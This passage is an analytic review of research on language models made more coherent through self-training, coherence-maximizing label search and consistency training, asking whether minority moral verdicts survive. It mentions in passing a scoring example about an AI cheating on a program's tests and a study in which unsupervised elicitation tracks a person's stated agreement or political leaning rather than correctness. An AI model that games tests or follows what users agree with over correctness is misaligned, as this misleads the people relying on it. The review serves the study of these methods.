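Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, proposed that something similar happens inside language models. A model learns from texts by many authors. If its confidence in each statement follows the share of authors who assert it, its beliefs (meaning only the probabilities it assigns to statements) can conflict even though every author was consistent. One of their examples of inconsistency comes from Delphi, a model built to give moral judgments. It answered that it is wrong to hurt a cat so that a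 dog can survive, wrong to hurt the dog so that the cat can survive, and wrong to let both die. These answers contradict each other if at least one of the three options must be permissible, which some philosophers deny.

The dilemma arises only with three or more statements that can't all be true together, though any two of them can. Consistent authors can't give majorities to two opposite verdicts on one question, because none of them asserts both. The dilemma therefore doesn't explain why a model changes its verdict when two options swap places.

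### 120 simulated societies

Betz and Richardson's experiments, an early demonstration, used a toy language with 200 names and two relations, which can stand for "taller than" and "shorter than" among tennis players. In this language, "A is taller than B", "B is taller than C" and "A is shorter than C" form a contradictory triple, although any two of them are consistent.

The researchers simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent height ranking of some or all of the players and wrote short texts drawing conclusions from it. The societies differed in how much of the ranking all authors shared. In half of the societies, authors stated any comparison they believed, and in the other half they compared only players fairly close in the ranking. The researchers trained a separate small language model from scratch on each society's 101,000 texts.

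To measure a belief, the researchers hid the relation in a sentence and recorded the probability the model gave to "taller". They compared this with the vote ratio, the share of authors who held that view, counting an author who expressed no view as half a vote. When more than two thirds of the authors had expressed a view, the models' beliefs typically differed from the vote ratio by 10 to 15 percentage points. When no author had expressed one, the vote ratio was 0.5 by definition, but the models' beliefs typically differed from it by 34 to 44 points. A model's initial lean can therefore reflect how common a view was among the people who wrote its training texts, which supports the premise that the lean does not track merit. On questions that few authors discuss, the lean must partly come from something else.

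Some models gave contradictory judgments on as many as one in five of the triples tested. Models tended to have more contradictions when their society's vote ratios had more, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson take this as strong evidence that discursive dilemmas caused the contradictions, since they see no other explanation. But this correlation accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models, so other causes probably contributed.

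### The size of a contradiction

To measure how badly a triple conflicts, Betz and Richardson sort the model's three confidences so that x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃. The triple violates their constraint if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, and the size of the violation is

x₁ + x₂ − 1.

The constraint comes from fuzzy logic, which assigns degrees of truth between 0 and 1. For example, a model might have the following confidences about the doctor's remark:

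- "It is wrong to deceive a patient" (the principle): 0.9
- "The remark deceives the patient" (the application): 0.7
- "The remark is permissible" (the verdict): 0.6

The two weakest confidences are 0.6 and 0.7, so the violation is 0.3. Lowering "permissible" from 0.6 to 0.3 removes the violation. This raises "wrong" from 0.4 to 0.7, so the minority judgment becomes the majority one.

If the weakest belief always gives way, the same three numbers in a different order lead to a different result:

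| Principle | Application | "Permissible" | Belief that falls to 0.3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | "Permissible" | The principle wins |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Principle | The case verdict wins |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Application | Both survive, and the remark no longer counts as deception |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Any of the three | Confidence decides nothing |

In the third row, the model keeps a strict principle by judging that it doesn't apply, as the third colleague did. The violation in the last row is 0.4, and lowering any one belief to 0.3 removes it. Sampling noise or the wording of the prompt could then determine which belief the model lowers.

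The measure itself allows a belief other than the weakest to change. In the first row, lowering the application from 0.7 to 0.4, again a change of 0.3, also removes the violation. Lowering the principle would take a larger change, from 0.9 to 0.4. The measure therefore gives the strongest belief some protection but treats the other two equally.

The violation measure also counts some honest disagreement as contradiction. In the group of three colleagues, two thirds support each of the conflicting statements. A model that gives each statement a probability of 2/3 has a violation of 1/3, although its probabilities match the views of three consistent people and break no rule of probability. The model would contradict itself only if it asserted all three statements outright. Confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 do break the rules of probability. At most two of the three statements can be true together,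 so their probabilities can add up to no more than 2, and these add up to 2.2. Training that lowers the measured violation could therefore correct an error in the second case but remove a record of disagreement in the first.

### Training on the consequences of strong beliefs

After the initial training, Betz and Richardson put each model through 600 steps of self-training. At each step, a program chose 200 prompts from statements in which the model had high confidence, and the model generated five continuations of each. The program kept the well-formed sentences from the 15% of texts that the model rated most likely, discarding texts with fewer than six such sentences. It then hid the relation in each sentence and trained the model to fill it in, without ever checking the sentences for contradictions.

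Contradictions still became much rarer. In societies with 15 authors who disagreed strongly and stated only the closer comparisons, the share of contradictory triples fell from roughly 15% to under 4%. A baseline that used the same procedure with the original authors' texts instead of the model's own brought no comparable improvement, so further training on consistent texts was not enough to produce the drop.

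Most models started out more confident overall than the vote ratios warranted. Their confidence dropped sharply at first, which may explain part of the early improvement, and then slowly recovered while contradictions continued to decline. The models therefore did not reduce contradictions by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, although that would have avoided every violation. In some groups, confidence ended up higher than in the vote ratios. Betz and Richardson suggest that such a model may have rationally consolidated its beliefs. But a model would also end up more certain than the divided authors whose texts it learned from if self-training had absorbed minority views into the majority view.

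The beliefs also appeared to converge, since they changed most in the early steps and their distance from the starting point eventually leveled off. Models that were more coherent at the start changed their beliefs less, while models trained on authors who strongly disagreed changed theirs more and reduced their contradictions more. If this carried over to moral questions, self-training would change a model's judgments most where the people who wrote its training texts disagreed most.

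The experiment can show that beliefs became more consistent and more stable, but not that they became more accurate. Betz and Richardson state that their design contains no ground truth. The authors in a society have different rankings, and no ranking is the correct one. Betz and Richardson call the final beliefs "epistemically superior", which is justified only if coherence is valuable in itself or usually leads toward the truth.

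### When a disbelieved conclusion wins

To explain the improvement, Betz and Richardson examined the logic of the generated texts. Most sentences were unrelated to the ones before them, but far more followed from earlier sentences than contradicted them. Occasionally, a model wrote a conclusion to which it gave low confidence when tested on that statement separately. Training on the conclusion would then raise that confidence.

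Something similar could happen with the doctor's remark. A model that starts from the principle and the application might write "so the remark is wrong", even though it answers "permissible" 60% of the time when asked directly. Training on that sentence would strengthen the minority verdict, whereas a hard pseudo-label would usually strengthen "permissible".

When questions are logically linked, strong beliefs about some of them can produce targets that go against the initial lean on another, so self-generated targets do not always favor that lean. Confidence still matters because the program takes its prompts from strong beliefs, but the relevant confidence is in the premises.

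A verdict that wins in this way is not necessarily better. Suppose the model is 90% confident that doctors should always spare patients distress, and 90% confident that telling a certain patient about a medication error would distress her. From these premises, it might conclude that the doctor should conceal the error. This would overturn its majority verdict that concealing the error is wrong, which most people would consider well supported.

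The study does not show which belief in a contradictory triple models usually give up. Betz and Richardson report how many triples conflict and by how much, but they do not track the individual members of each triple. They did find that the models' confidence in the most disbelieved sentences of their own texts rose substantially during self-training. We would expect this rise whether models adopted the conclusions they had disbelieved or gave up the premises and stopped writing those conclusions. In the doctor example, the first change would favor "wrong" and the second "permissible", and both would reduce the number of contradictions.

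The toy language also has nothing like a moral principle. Every sentence compares two players, so no statement is more general than another, and any two members of a triple can serve as premises against the third. The experiment therefore can't show whether general principles tend to override verdicts on cases. The simulated authors also drew only valid conclusions, whereas people who write about ethics often start from the verdict they want and look for premises that fit it. A model that learned to argue that way could write "permissible" first and then deny that the remark is deceptive.

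### How far premises can move a conclusion

In a follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained 60 new models on the same kind of toy language and measured each model's confidence in a conclusion with and without the premises in the prompt. Adding premises that entailed the conclusion nearly always raised the model's confidence in it, usually to almost 1. The main exceptions were conclusions in which the model had very low confidence without the premises.

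If moral judgments behave similarly, a minority verdict with a probability of 0.4 could gain a great deal from an argument, while one with a probability of 0.01 might gain little. So if entropy minimization or voting has already pushed a verdict's probability close to zero, good premises may no longer be enough to restore it.

In the follow-up, self-training again made contradictions less common. The researchers then added a statement contradicting an assumption shared by all the authors, such as that one player is taller than another. In one version, the new statement appeared in a fifth of the prompts from which the models wrote their training texts. The models came to believe it fully, even when they had completely rejected it before, and adjusted many related beliefs without becoming much less consistent. When self-training stopped and the models trained on their earlier beliefs together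 with the new statement, the measures of contradiction more than quadrupled.

A model can therefore lose a strong belief if the developer keeps putting the denial of that belief into the prompts. For moral questions, the developer could insert "It is wrong to deceive a patient" and have the model derive the consequences. The training targets would then no longer come from the model alone, as is also the case when a panel supplies verdicts.

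Betz and Richardson could not predict how a particular belief would change. The same model reacted very differently to new statements that contradicted equally well-connected assumptions. They call the detailed dynamics "by and large opaque" and suggest that the random content of the generated texts may be partly responsible. If so, when two moral judgments conflict, the one that survives could differ between training runs that start from the same model.

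### Contradictions in natural language

Both studies left open whether self-training would have the same effect in a natural language such as English. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues tested a related method on English factual claims in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024). Their method searches explicitly for contradictions and starts from a model that has already learned from ordinary text, so the test doesn't replicate either study.

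The model first writes some claims, called seeds. For each seed, it writes further claims that follow from it or contradict it, and then estimates the probability that each claim is true. A program considers the possible ways of labeling the claims true or false and discards those that break the logical links. For each remaining labeling, it multiplies the probabilities of the individual labels, and it chooses the labeling with the highest product. This labeling can mark a seed as false. The model then trains on the result.

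Applied to a contradictory triple, this selection rule does say which belief should yield. With confidences of 0.9 for the principle, 0.7 for the application and 0.6 for "permissible", the three ways of rejecting a single statement have these probabilities:

- reject "permissible": 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252
- reject the application: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.162
- reject the principle: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042

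The rule rejects "permissible", the weakest belief, whatever its merit.

In the experiments, the method compared each seed with several related claims, and their number can also change the outcome. Suppose the seed is "It is wrong to deceive a patient to spare her distress", with a probability of 0.8. The model derives the verdict "wrong" for several cases from it, but gives each of those verdicts a probability of only 0.4. With three cases, accepting the principle and all its consequences has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4³ = 0.051. Rejecting the principle and keeping "permissible" in all three cases has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6³ = 0.043, so the method keeps the principle and overturns three majority verdicts. With four cases, the probabilities are 0.020 and 0.026, so the method rejects the principle.

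So the outcome depends on how many cases the model happens to write down. The multiplication also treats each case as separate evidence against the principle. If all four verdicts come from the same excessive concern for comfort, the calculation counts one error four times.

On CREAK, a collection of true and false claims about people, places and other things, the method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the consistency step, accuracy reached 77.5%. Training only on seeds to which the model already assigned high probability gave 80.0%, which was not significantly worse than the full method across three runs. Much of the gain may therefore have come from training on high-probability claims rather than from resolving contradictions.

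A second test used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. Akyürek and colleagues counted how often the model called both claims true and how often it judged both correctly:

| Training | Both called true | Both judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| Seeds only | 20.4% | 47.6% |
| Seeds and contradictions | 12.0% | 47.6% |
| Seeds, contradictions and implications | 19.2% | 49.6% |

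At first, training made the model less likely to call both claims in a pair true and increased the share of pairs it judged correctly. Adding contradictions to the seeds removed more than a third of the remaining both-true cases but did not change the share of pairs judged correctly. Even for factual claims, a model can become more consistent without getting more pairs right.

Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the method improves accuracy on a question if the seed answers are correct often enough and seeing a correct seed makes the model sufficiently more likely to answer correctly. For example, if seeds are right at least 80% of the time, a correct seed must on average multiply the probability of a correct answer by at least 1.25. Researchers can test these conditions on claims about geography or history. For moral principles they would need an independent standard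 of correctness, and the premise that confidence is a poor guide to merit gives reason to doubt that the seeds are correct often enough. The same difficulty applies to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which links a process modeled on reflective equilibrium to greater accuracy and truthfulness.

Moral reasoning in natural language can also fail because relevant facts are lost. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines discussions among several AI agents, including some about everyday moral conflicts. One test used uncontroversial cases that a single model judged correctly when it had the full description. After agents discussed these cases, the final judgment was wrong in 19.2% of them, which the researchers attribute to facts the agents dropped during discussion. Across models and discussion formats, the final majority generally matched the model's direct answer 65%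 to 76% of the time, so discussion often left the initial judgment unchanged.

These agents did not train on their discussions, but a method that used such texts as training data could have the same problem. In the toy language, each premise is one short sentence and a conclusion follows from two premises, but the case for calling the doctor's remark wrong might depend on a detail in the description, such as the patient having asked twice how long she had to live. If the model leaves that detail out of its summary, the premise that the remark deceives her loses its support before the model draws a conclusion from it.

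## Searching for the most coherent set of moral labels

Akyürek and colleagues' method picks the most probable consistent labeling for a few related claims, treating each claim's probability as fixed. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) labels whole datasets and lets each label's probability depend on all the others. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of true/false labels that fit together best according to the model, which then trains on that set. These are hard pseudo-labels, but ICM chooses them for their fit with one another rather than taking the model's separate answer to each question.

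Wen and colleagues mostly applied ICM to base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as chatbots. A base model often answers direct questions badly, but they argue that it has already learned concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness, so training only needs to bring these concepts out.

### How the search works

Each example is a claim, such as "It is wrong to lie to a dying patient to spare her distress", and its label is "true" or "false". A set D of labeled examples gets the score

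U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − I(D),

where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The sum is called mutual predictability. To calculate one term, the program hides a label, puts the other examples and their labels into the prompt, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. I(D) is the number of contradictions between pairs of labels, and α sets the balance between the two parts, usually at 20 to 50.

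Without the contradiction check, I(D), a set with the same label everywhere could score well, because a model given a hundred claims marked "true" assigns a high probability to "true" for the next one. When the researchers removed the check on Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot replies, the search almost always ended with the same label on every example.

There are too many possible label sets to score them all, so ICM builds one up in steps:

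1. The program gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and resolves any contradictions among them.
2. It draws another example, which may already have a label, and proposes the label that the model finds most probable given the rest of the set.
3. If the proposal contradicts an existing label, the program lists the consistent ways to label the two examples and picks the one with the highest score.
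4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks during the search.
5. After many such steps, the model trains on the finished set.

Because the starting labels are random, the model's initial lean on a question does not directly decide its label. The model's leanings enter at step 2, through its predictions about what one label implies for another. The starting labels also have limited influence. When Wen and colleagues made all of them wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell only moderately, because later steps corrected the early mistakes. In majority voting, by contrast, early votes often decide the winner.

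### Why an odd verdict gets relabeled

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair claims that lying is more harmless than honesty and the reverse, and the other that cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code and the reverse. The contradiction check allows only one "true" in each pair. A set of labels that favors honesty and cheating passes this check but scores badly, because a model shown that honesty is more harmless than lying predicts that correct code is more harmless than cheating. A set that favors lying and cheating also passes, and it scores below the set that favors honesty and correct code only because the model's concept of harmlessness makes it improbable.

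The same calculation shows what happens to an exception. Suppose the set contains five lies told to patients. Four are labeled "wrong", and the lie to the dying patient is labeled "permissible". Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.9 when the other four labels are all "wrong", and 0.7 when one of them is "permissible".

| Label for the dying patient | Four other lies | Dying patient | Mutual predictability |
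|---|---|---|---|
| "Permissible" | 4 × log 0.7 = −1.43 | log 0.1 = −2.30 | −3.73 |
| "Wrong" | 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42 | log 0.9 = −0.11 | −0.53 |

The exception lowers the score because the other labels predict it badly and because it makes them harder to predict. With α at 50, relabeling it raises the score by 160. Changing it back would lower the score by the same amount, and even at the start of the search the program would accept that change with a probability of about one in nine million. The program would not normally propose the change either, because it proposes the more probable label.

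As with self-distillation, the exception can survive if the model recognizes a reason for it. Suppose the description mentions that the patient had asked not to hear her prognosis. The model might then give "permissible" a probability of 0.7 despite the four "wrong" labels, and still give each of those four labels a probability of 0.9. Keeping the exception now scores −0.78 and relabeling it scores −1.63, so the exception survives, although only as a hard label that does not record a 60/40 split.

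The contradiction check compares labels two at a time, so it would miss a conflict that appears only when a principle, its application and a verdict are considered together.

### The version for large datasets

The standard search settles a contradiction in favor of the label that fits the rest of the set, which may not be the label in which the model was most confident at first. Wen and colleagues also built a faster version that starts from the model's own labels and repeatedly retrains the model on most of the data to relabel the remainder. Whenever linked labels conflict, the program keeps the one in which the model is most confident and changes the others to agree with it. For example, if the model gives a probability of 0.8 to "lying to her is better than telling her" and 0.7 to "telling her is better than lying to her", the program marks the first claim true and the second false.

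When linked labels conflict, this version assumes that self-generated targets favor the more confident verdict, although retraining can change which verdict is more confident before the next round.

This is also the version closest to commercial use. Wen and colleagues used it to train a reward model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning. They then used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic. A stronger reward model gave this assistant about the same average score as one trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and coding.

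### Results on moral questions

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral judgments. They used four open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B, and three sources of questions:

- Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments on everyday situations, from which they drew 2,024. One of the claims is "It's polite to quit a job with no notice."
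- ETHICS, from which they drew 1,024 examples for each of four frameworks. The deontology examples ask whether an excuse releases someone from a duty, for instance, and the utilitarian ones ask which of two situations is more pleasant.
- Statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 social groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property", for a total of 8,094.

On Norm Bank, ICM's labels agreed with the crowd at least 81% of the time for every model. Without examples, the Llama-3.1-8B base model did barely better than chance and the 70B model reached about 75%. The chatbot versions of the four models did better than the base models but worse than ICM. Training on ICM's labels worked slightly better than training on human labels for three of the four models.

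The results on ETHICS varied more by framework:

| Framework | Model | Base model | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense morality | Mistral-7B | 67% | 96% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama-3.1-8B | about 58% | 80% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama-3.1-70B | under 80% | 94% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 82% |
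| Utilitarianism | Mistral-7B | 49% | 60% |

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low utilitarian scores to the difficulty of weighing outcomes. The questions may also have less obvious answers. One is whether an afternoon of hide-and-seek is more pleasant if it makes a little brother giggle or if it tires him out enough to nap without whining.

The error rate on the human-rights statements was 11.97% for the base models, 9.85% for the chatbot versions and 4.1% for ICM's labels. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

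This test suits ICM unusually well. Every right applies to every group, so a label that singles out one group is always an error. ICM tends to remove labels that stand out from their neighbors, which is surely correct for these rights. The test therefore shows that ICM can remove unjustified exceptions, but it contains no justified exceptions that ICM could wrongly remove.

The weaker results on religion, sexual orientation and gender identity might mean that the models' training texts contain more disagreement about the rights of these groups, which would make the neighboring labels less helpful. Some of the errors may also come from judging legal rights instead of moral ones. For example, a model could mark the statement that polyamorous people have the right to marry as false because few legal systems let them marry more than one partner. All the models made fewer errors when the statements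 used "should have the right" instead, which fits this explanation, although Alizadeh and colleagues take it as a sign that the models have learned human aspirations against bias.

### How much of the gain comes from coherence

Some of these gains may come just from showing the model what the task looks like. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, repeated the tests of Wen and colleagues on mathematics, truthfulness and helpfulness with simpler methods. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a base model without examples and the same model with many correctly labeled ones. They also found that a stray space at the end of the original prompts had lowered the scores of the models without examples.

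Alizadeh and colleagues did not include a comparison with random labels, so we can't tell how much of a rise such as 65% to 86% came from coherence among moral judgments and how much came from examples of the format.

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested a method without the search. The model labels some examples, the program settles contradictions in favor of the most confident label, and the results become the examples for the next round. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Choosing only the most confident predictions as examples added little, so confidence seems to have helped mainly in settling contradictions. On these tasks, settling them this way generally improved accuracy, which is evidence that confidence can track correctness when a question has a clear answer.

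Two of their other findings weaken the evidence for ICM. When they ran the original code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labeled 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems. On TruthfulQA, the contradiction check used the true labels to decide which answers had to agree, so one obviously false answer could reveal the labels of several others. ICM's 90.9% there, against 92.0% for training on the true labels, is therefore not a fair measure of what a model can do without supervision.

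### What agreement with a consensus can show

An accuracy of 81% on Norm Bank means the labels matched the crowd workers' judgments in 81% of cases. Norm Bank's creators describe it as a record of the participants' views, not as a standard of what is right. ETHICS selects more strongly for agreement. Its creators had several people rate each example, required a consensus such as four out of five, and discarded ambiguous examples. They took longer cases from a Reddit forum where users vote on who behaved badly, and again kept only those with strong agreement. Norm Bank also includes commonsense examples from ETHICS.

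Such filters make sense for a test of whether a model knows widely shared norms. One example in ETHICS is feeding a neighbor's dog expired meat, which few people would defend. If a base model calls this acceptable and ICM changes the label, the change is very likely a correction. So the results are evidence that coherence can lead a model toward well-supported verdicts. At least in clear cases, they also count against the premise that a model's leanings are unrelated to merit.

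But the filter mostly removes the cases where a minority judgment would have the best chance of being right. If people split 60/40 on the doctor question, at least four of five randomly chosen raters would agree only 42% of the time, so the question would usually drop out. When it did pass, the raters would have agreed on the less common verdict about a fifth of the time. Whichever verdict they agreed on, its label in the dataset would look as settled as the label for the dog question.

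Accuracy can even reward the loss of a justified minority verdict. Suppose that the crowd is right on 95 of 100 questions and wrong on the other five, and that a model starts with the right verdict on those five. Two training methods could then give these results:

| | Matches the crowd | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Method that adopts the crowd's five mistakes | 95 | 90 |
| Method that keeps the five right verdicts | 90 | 95 |

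Both methods leave the model with five other mistakes. A developer who sees only the middle column would choose the first method. To find out which verdicts ICM had absorbed, researchers would need to list the labels it changed and have people judge the reasons for each label without knowing which one ICM chose.

A related problem affects the claim that ICM can outperform human supervision. On Alpaca, training on ICM's labels gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for human labels. Each human training label came from one person, while the test's correct answers were the majority verdicts of four. ICM may therefore have been better than a single person at matching the majority view, which is not the same as judging the replies better.

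### When the model finds something else more salient

Searching for coherent labels can only recover a concept that the model already connects with the question. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems. They defined the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model did not associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem.

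That preference was arbitrary, whereas a minority moral view usually comes with reasons that the model may have read. Still, a developer who asked only whether an act was wrong could not expect ICM to apply the standards of a small tradition that forbids all lies. ICM would more likely find whichever moral outlook makes the labels most coherent for that model.

The outlook the search finds may not be a moral one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested unsupervised methods on data with prominent but misleading features. They used a method that feeds a model's predictions back into its prompts, which takes less compute than ICM and had produced labels of similar accuracy. They also tested probes, which read answers from a model's internal activations.

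In one test, the model had to identify which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and a different verb tense by less than two. The researchers suggest that agreement with a person is more salient to the model than these surface features, so the methods are more likely to pick up agreement instead of correctness.

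Another test used political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. Although the prompt was about accuracy, almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The model was the small Llama 3.1 8B, which may not have learned whether many of the statements were true. But labels that sort statements by political side are highly coherent, and someone without an answer key could easily mistake them for a successful result.

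Moral questions contain many features of this kind. A description of the doctor's case might mention that the family approved of the lie. If their approval is more salient to the model than the patient's interest in the truth, a coherent set of labels could follow approval in every case. The labels could also follow care, given the earlier evidence that models favor care and fairness, although care is at least a moral consideration.

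Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics solutions with contested political claims, such as typical liberal or conservative positions. They wanted methods to be confident about the mathematics and to give the political claims scores near the middle, so they measured how much of the spread in scores came from the mathematics. Equal confidence in both kinds of claim would give about 50%. Every method that worked without labels from the test domain stayed below 60%, including some that judged the mathematics well, so these methods were nearly as confident about the contested claims as about the mathematics. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, but it is the closest of these tests to the case of the dying patient.

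### Coherence as regularization

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* offers a theoretical defense of methods like ICM. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as

Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1),

which is the log-probability of the whole set. ICM's score is a close relative that predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. The negative of coherence is the number of bits it takes to describe the set using the model's predictions. Favoring coherent answers is therefore a form of regularization, because it penalizes sets that need a long description.

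The theory assumes that the correct answers to N questions are known. It chooses the set of answers with the highest accuracy on those questions after subtracting the penalty

√((2 × bits + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N),

where δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 known answers and δ at 0.01, a set that takes 20 bits to describe gets a penalty of 0.16, and one that takes 200 bits gets 0.45. An exception with a probability of 0.1 costs 3.3 bits, while a label with a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.15. The exception can still earn its place if it helps the set match the known answers.

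ICM has no known answers, so it has nothing to offset the penalty for an exception. The researchers reply that the model's original training already contains the equivalent of known answers, so maximizing coherence alone can have the same effect. They support this conjecture with a heuristic argument but do not prove it.

The researchers prove that a guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the model's predictions are as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a base model is the best available approximation to that process. The proof covers worst-case outcomes for very small values of δ. It also assumes that the order of the answers doesn't affect their joint probability, which is only approximately true for real language models. The researchers note that a method with the best guarantee may not be the best in practice, and they have not compared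 coherence with other forms of regularization.

For contested moral questions, the definition of accuracy matters more than any of these conditions. The theory defines accuracy as the probability that an answer matches one drawn from the process that generated the data. If that process answers the doctor question "permissible" 60% of the time, "permissible" has an accuracy of 0.6 and "wrong" 0.4. The minority verdict is less accurate by definition, whatever the reasons for it. The guarantee therefore supports using coherence to recover what people tend to say. It supports using coherence to find the better answer only if what people tend to say is a good guide to which answer is better.

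However, the most coherent set of answers can include minority answers to individual questions. In an example from the same work, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% use mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, split evenly among the four combinations at 17.5% each. Mayonnaise is the least popular of the three choices for either food, but "mayonnaise on both" is the most common combination and therefore the most coherent pair of answers. A minority moral outlook could win in the same way if its supporters apply it consistently while everyone else is divided. This weakens the premise about initial leans on single questions, although the winner is still the most probable combination and not necessarily the best supported.

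The researchers' experiments suggest that the search for coherence can also go too far. They had a model with one billion parameters repeatedly revise its answers to 100 mathematics problems in light of its other answers. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, but the best round of each run averaged 45.9%. Some of that difference is luck, since the best of 40 rounds will look good partly by chance. The researchers recommend stopping when desirable properties such as accuracy begin to decline. On the doctor question, nobody could measure a decline in accuracy without an independent standard.

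They also consider the objection that a set of answers could be coherent but false. They reply that the model's knowledge rules out most such sets, and that people have exposed mistaken ideologies by finding incoherence in them, as when the defense of slavery conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. In their account, though, the incoherence appeared because of new observations and ideas, which a search over fixed questions with a fixed model doesn't receive. Defenders of slavery could also have made their views coherent by denying that rights were universal. In a society where most writing took their side, labels that matched those views might well have been the more predictable set for a model trained on that writing.

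## Training for consistent moral verdicts

ICM searches for labels that fit together across a fixed set of questions. Other methods train a model to give the same verdict when the wording, the order of the options or the point of view changes. A developer can measure this agreement without an answer key, which makes it an attractive target for moral training. But when two verdicts conflict, agreement improves by the same amount whichever one the model drops.

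### Measuring consistency

The usual measure is the share of questions on which the verdict survives a change that has no moral weight. Zhou and colleagues write it as

τ = (1/N) × Σ I(M(e) = M(e′)),

where N is the number of questions, e is a question, e′ is its altered version, M(e) is the model's answer, and I is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The flip rate is 1 − τ.

The score depends heavily on the type of alteration. Suppose a model always answers "B", regardless of the options. If the program swaps the letters and leaves the texts in place, "B" refers to the other action and the model scores 0. If the program moves each text together with its letter, "B" still refers to the same action and the model scores 1. On ambiguous scenarios, the scores of Llama-2-13b, an old model with a strong preference for B, differed by almost 80 percentage points between these two swaps.

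Verdicts also flip by chance. If a model answers "permissible" with probability p in either order, two independent replies conflict with probability 2p(1 − p). For the 60/40 split on the doctor question, that is 48%, even though the order has no effect. If training moved the split to either 99/1 or 1/99, the rate would fall to 2%.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports that in four models, the more divided a model's repeated verdicts on a scenario were, the more likely its verdict was to flip after a change to the prompt. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Training against flips would therefore most affect scenarios with a sizable minority verdict.

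Estimates of how inconsistent current models are vary widely. The August 2026 study by Nokhiz and colleagues, which found conflicts in seven of nine pairs of replies about lying to a dying mother, covered four scenarios in all. The researchers ran the same test on each scenario under three ethical frameworks, with a set of three prompts for each framework. Adding up their individual results gives these totals:

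| Framework | Conflicting pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology (duties and rules) | 9 of 36 | 25% |
| Utilitarianism (outcomes) | 7 of 36 | 19% |
| Virtue ethics (character) | 3 of 36 | 8% |

The overall rate is about 18%, and the 78% figure is for the worst scenario under one framework. The prompts within a set also raise different moral considerations. One describes the lie as a violation of the duty to be truthful, and another describes telling the truth as a failure to protect a vulnerable person. A model that responds to both considerations could easily give conflicting replies.

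Larger and newer models did better on plain paraphrases. Each of the five models Madur tested kept its verdict on at least nine of ten pairs, with or without extended reasoning. Because there were only ten pairs, each model's rate is uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way.

### A tournament of moral arguments

In an October 2026 study from Google DeepMind, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained Gemma-4 4B to argue well about moral dilemmas, in the hope that it would then judge them better. They used the 156 conflicts from classic novels that had passed their logic check. Training worked as follows:

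1. Each prompt combines a dilemma with one of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, which makes 780 prompts. The model writes eight answers to each.
2. The same model compares all 28 pairs of answers for the quality of their arguments, once in each order. If its preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
3. A statistical model converts the results into a strength s for each answer. The probability that answer i beats answer j is e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν·e^(sⱼ)), where a value of ν above 1 leaves room for ties. With ν at 1.5, for example, an answer that is one unit stronger wins 64% of the time, loses 20% and ties 16%.
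4. The program adjusts each strength to penalize answers that are long for their group, then compares it with the average of the other seven. Training makes the better answers more likely, but adjusts only the visible text and not the hidden reasoning before it.

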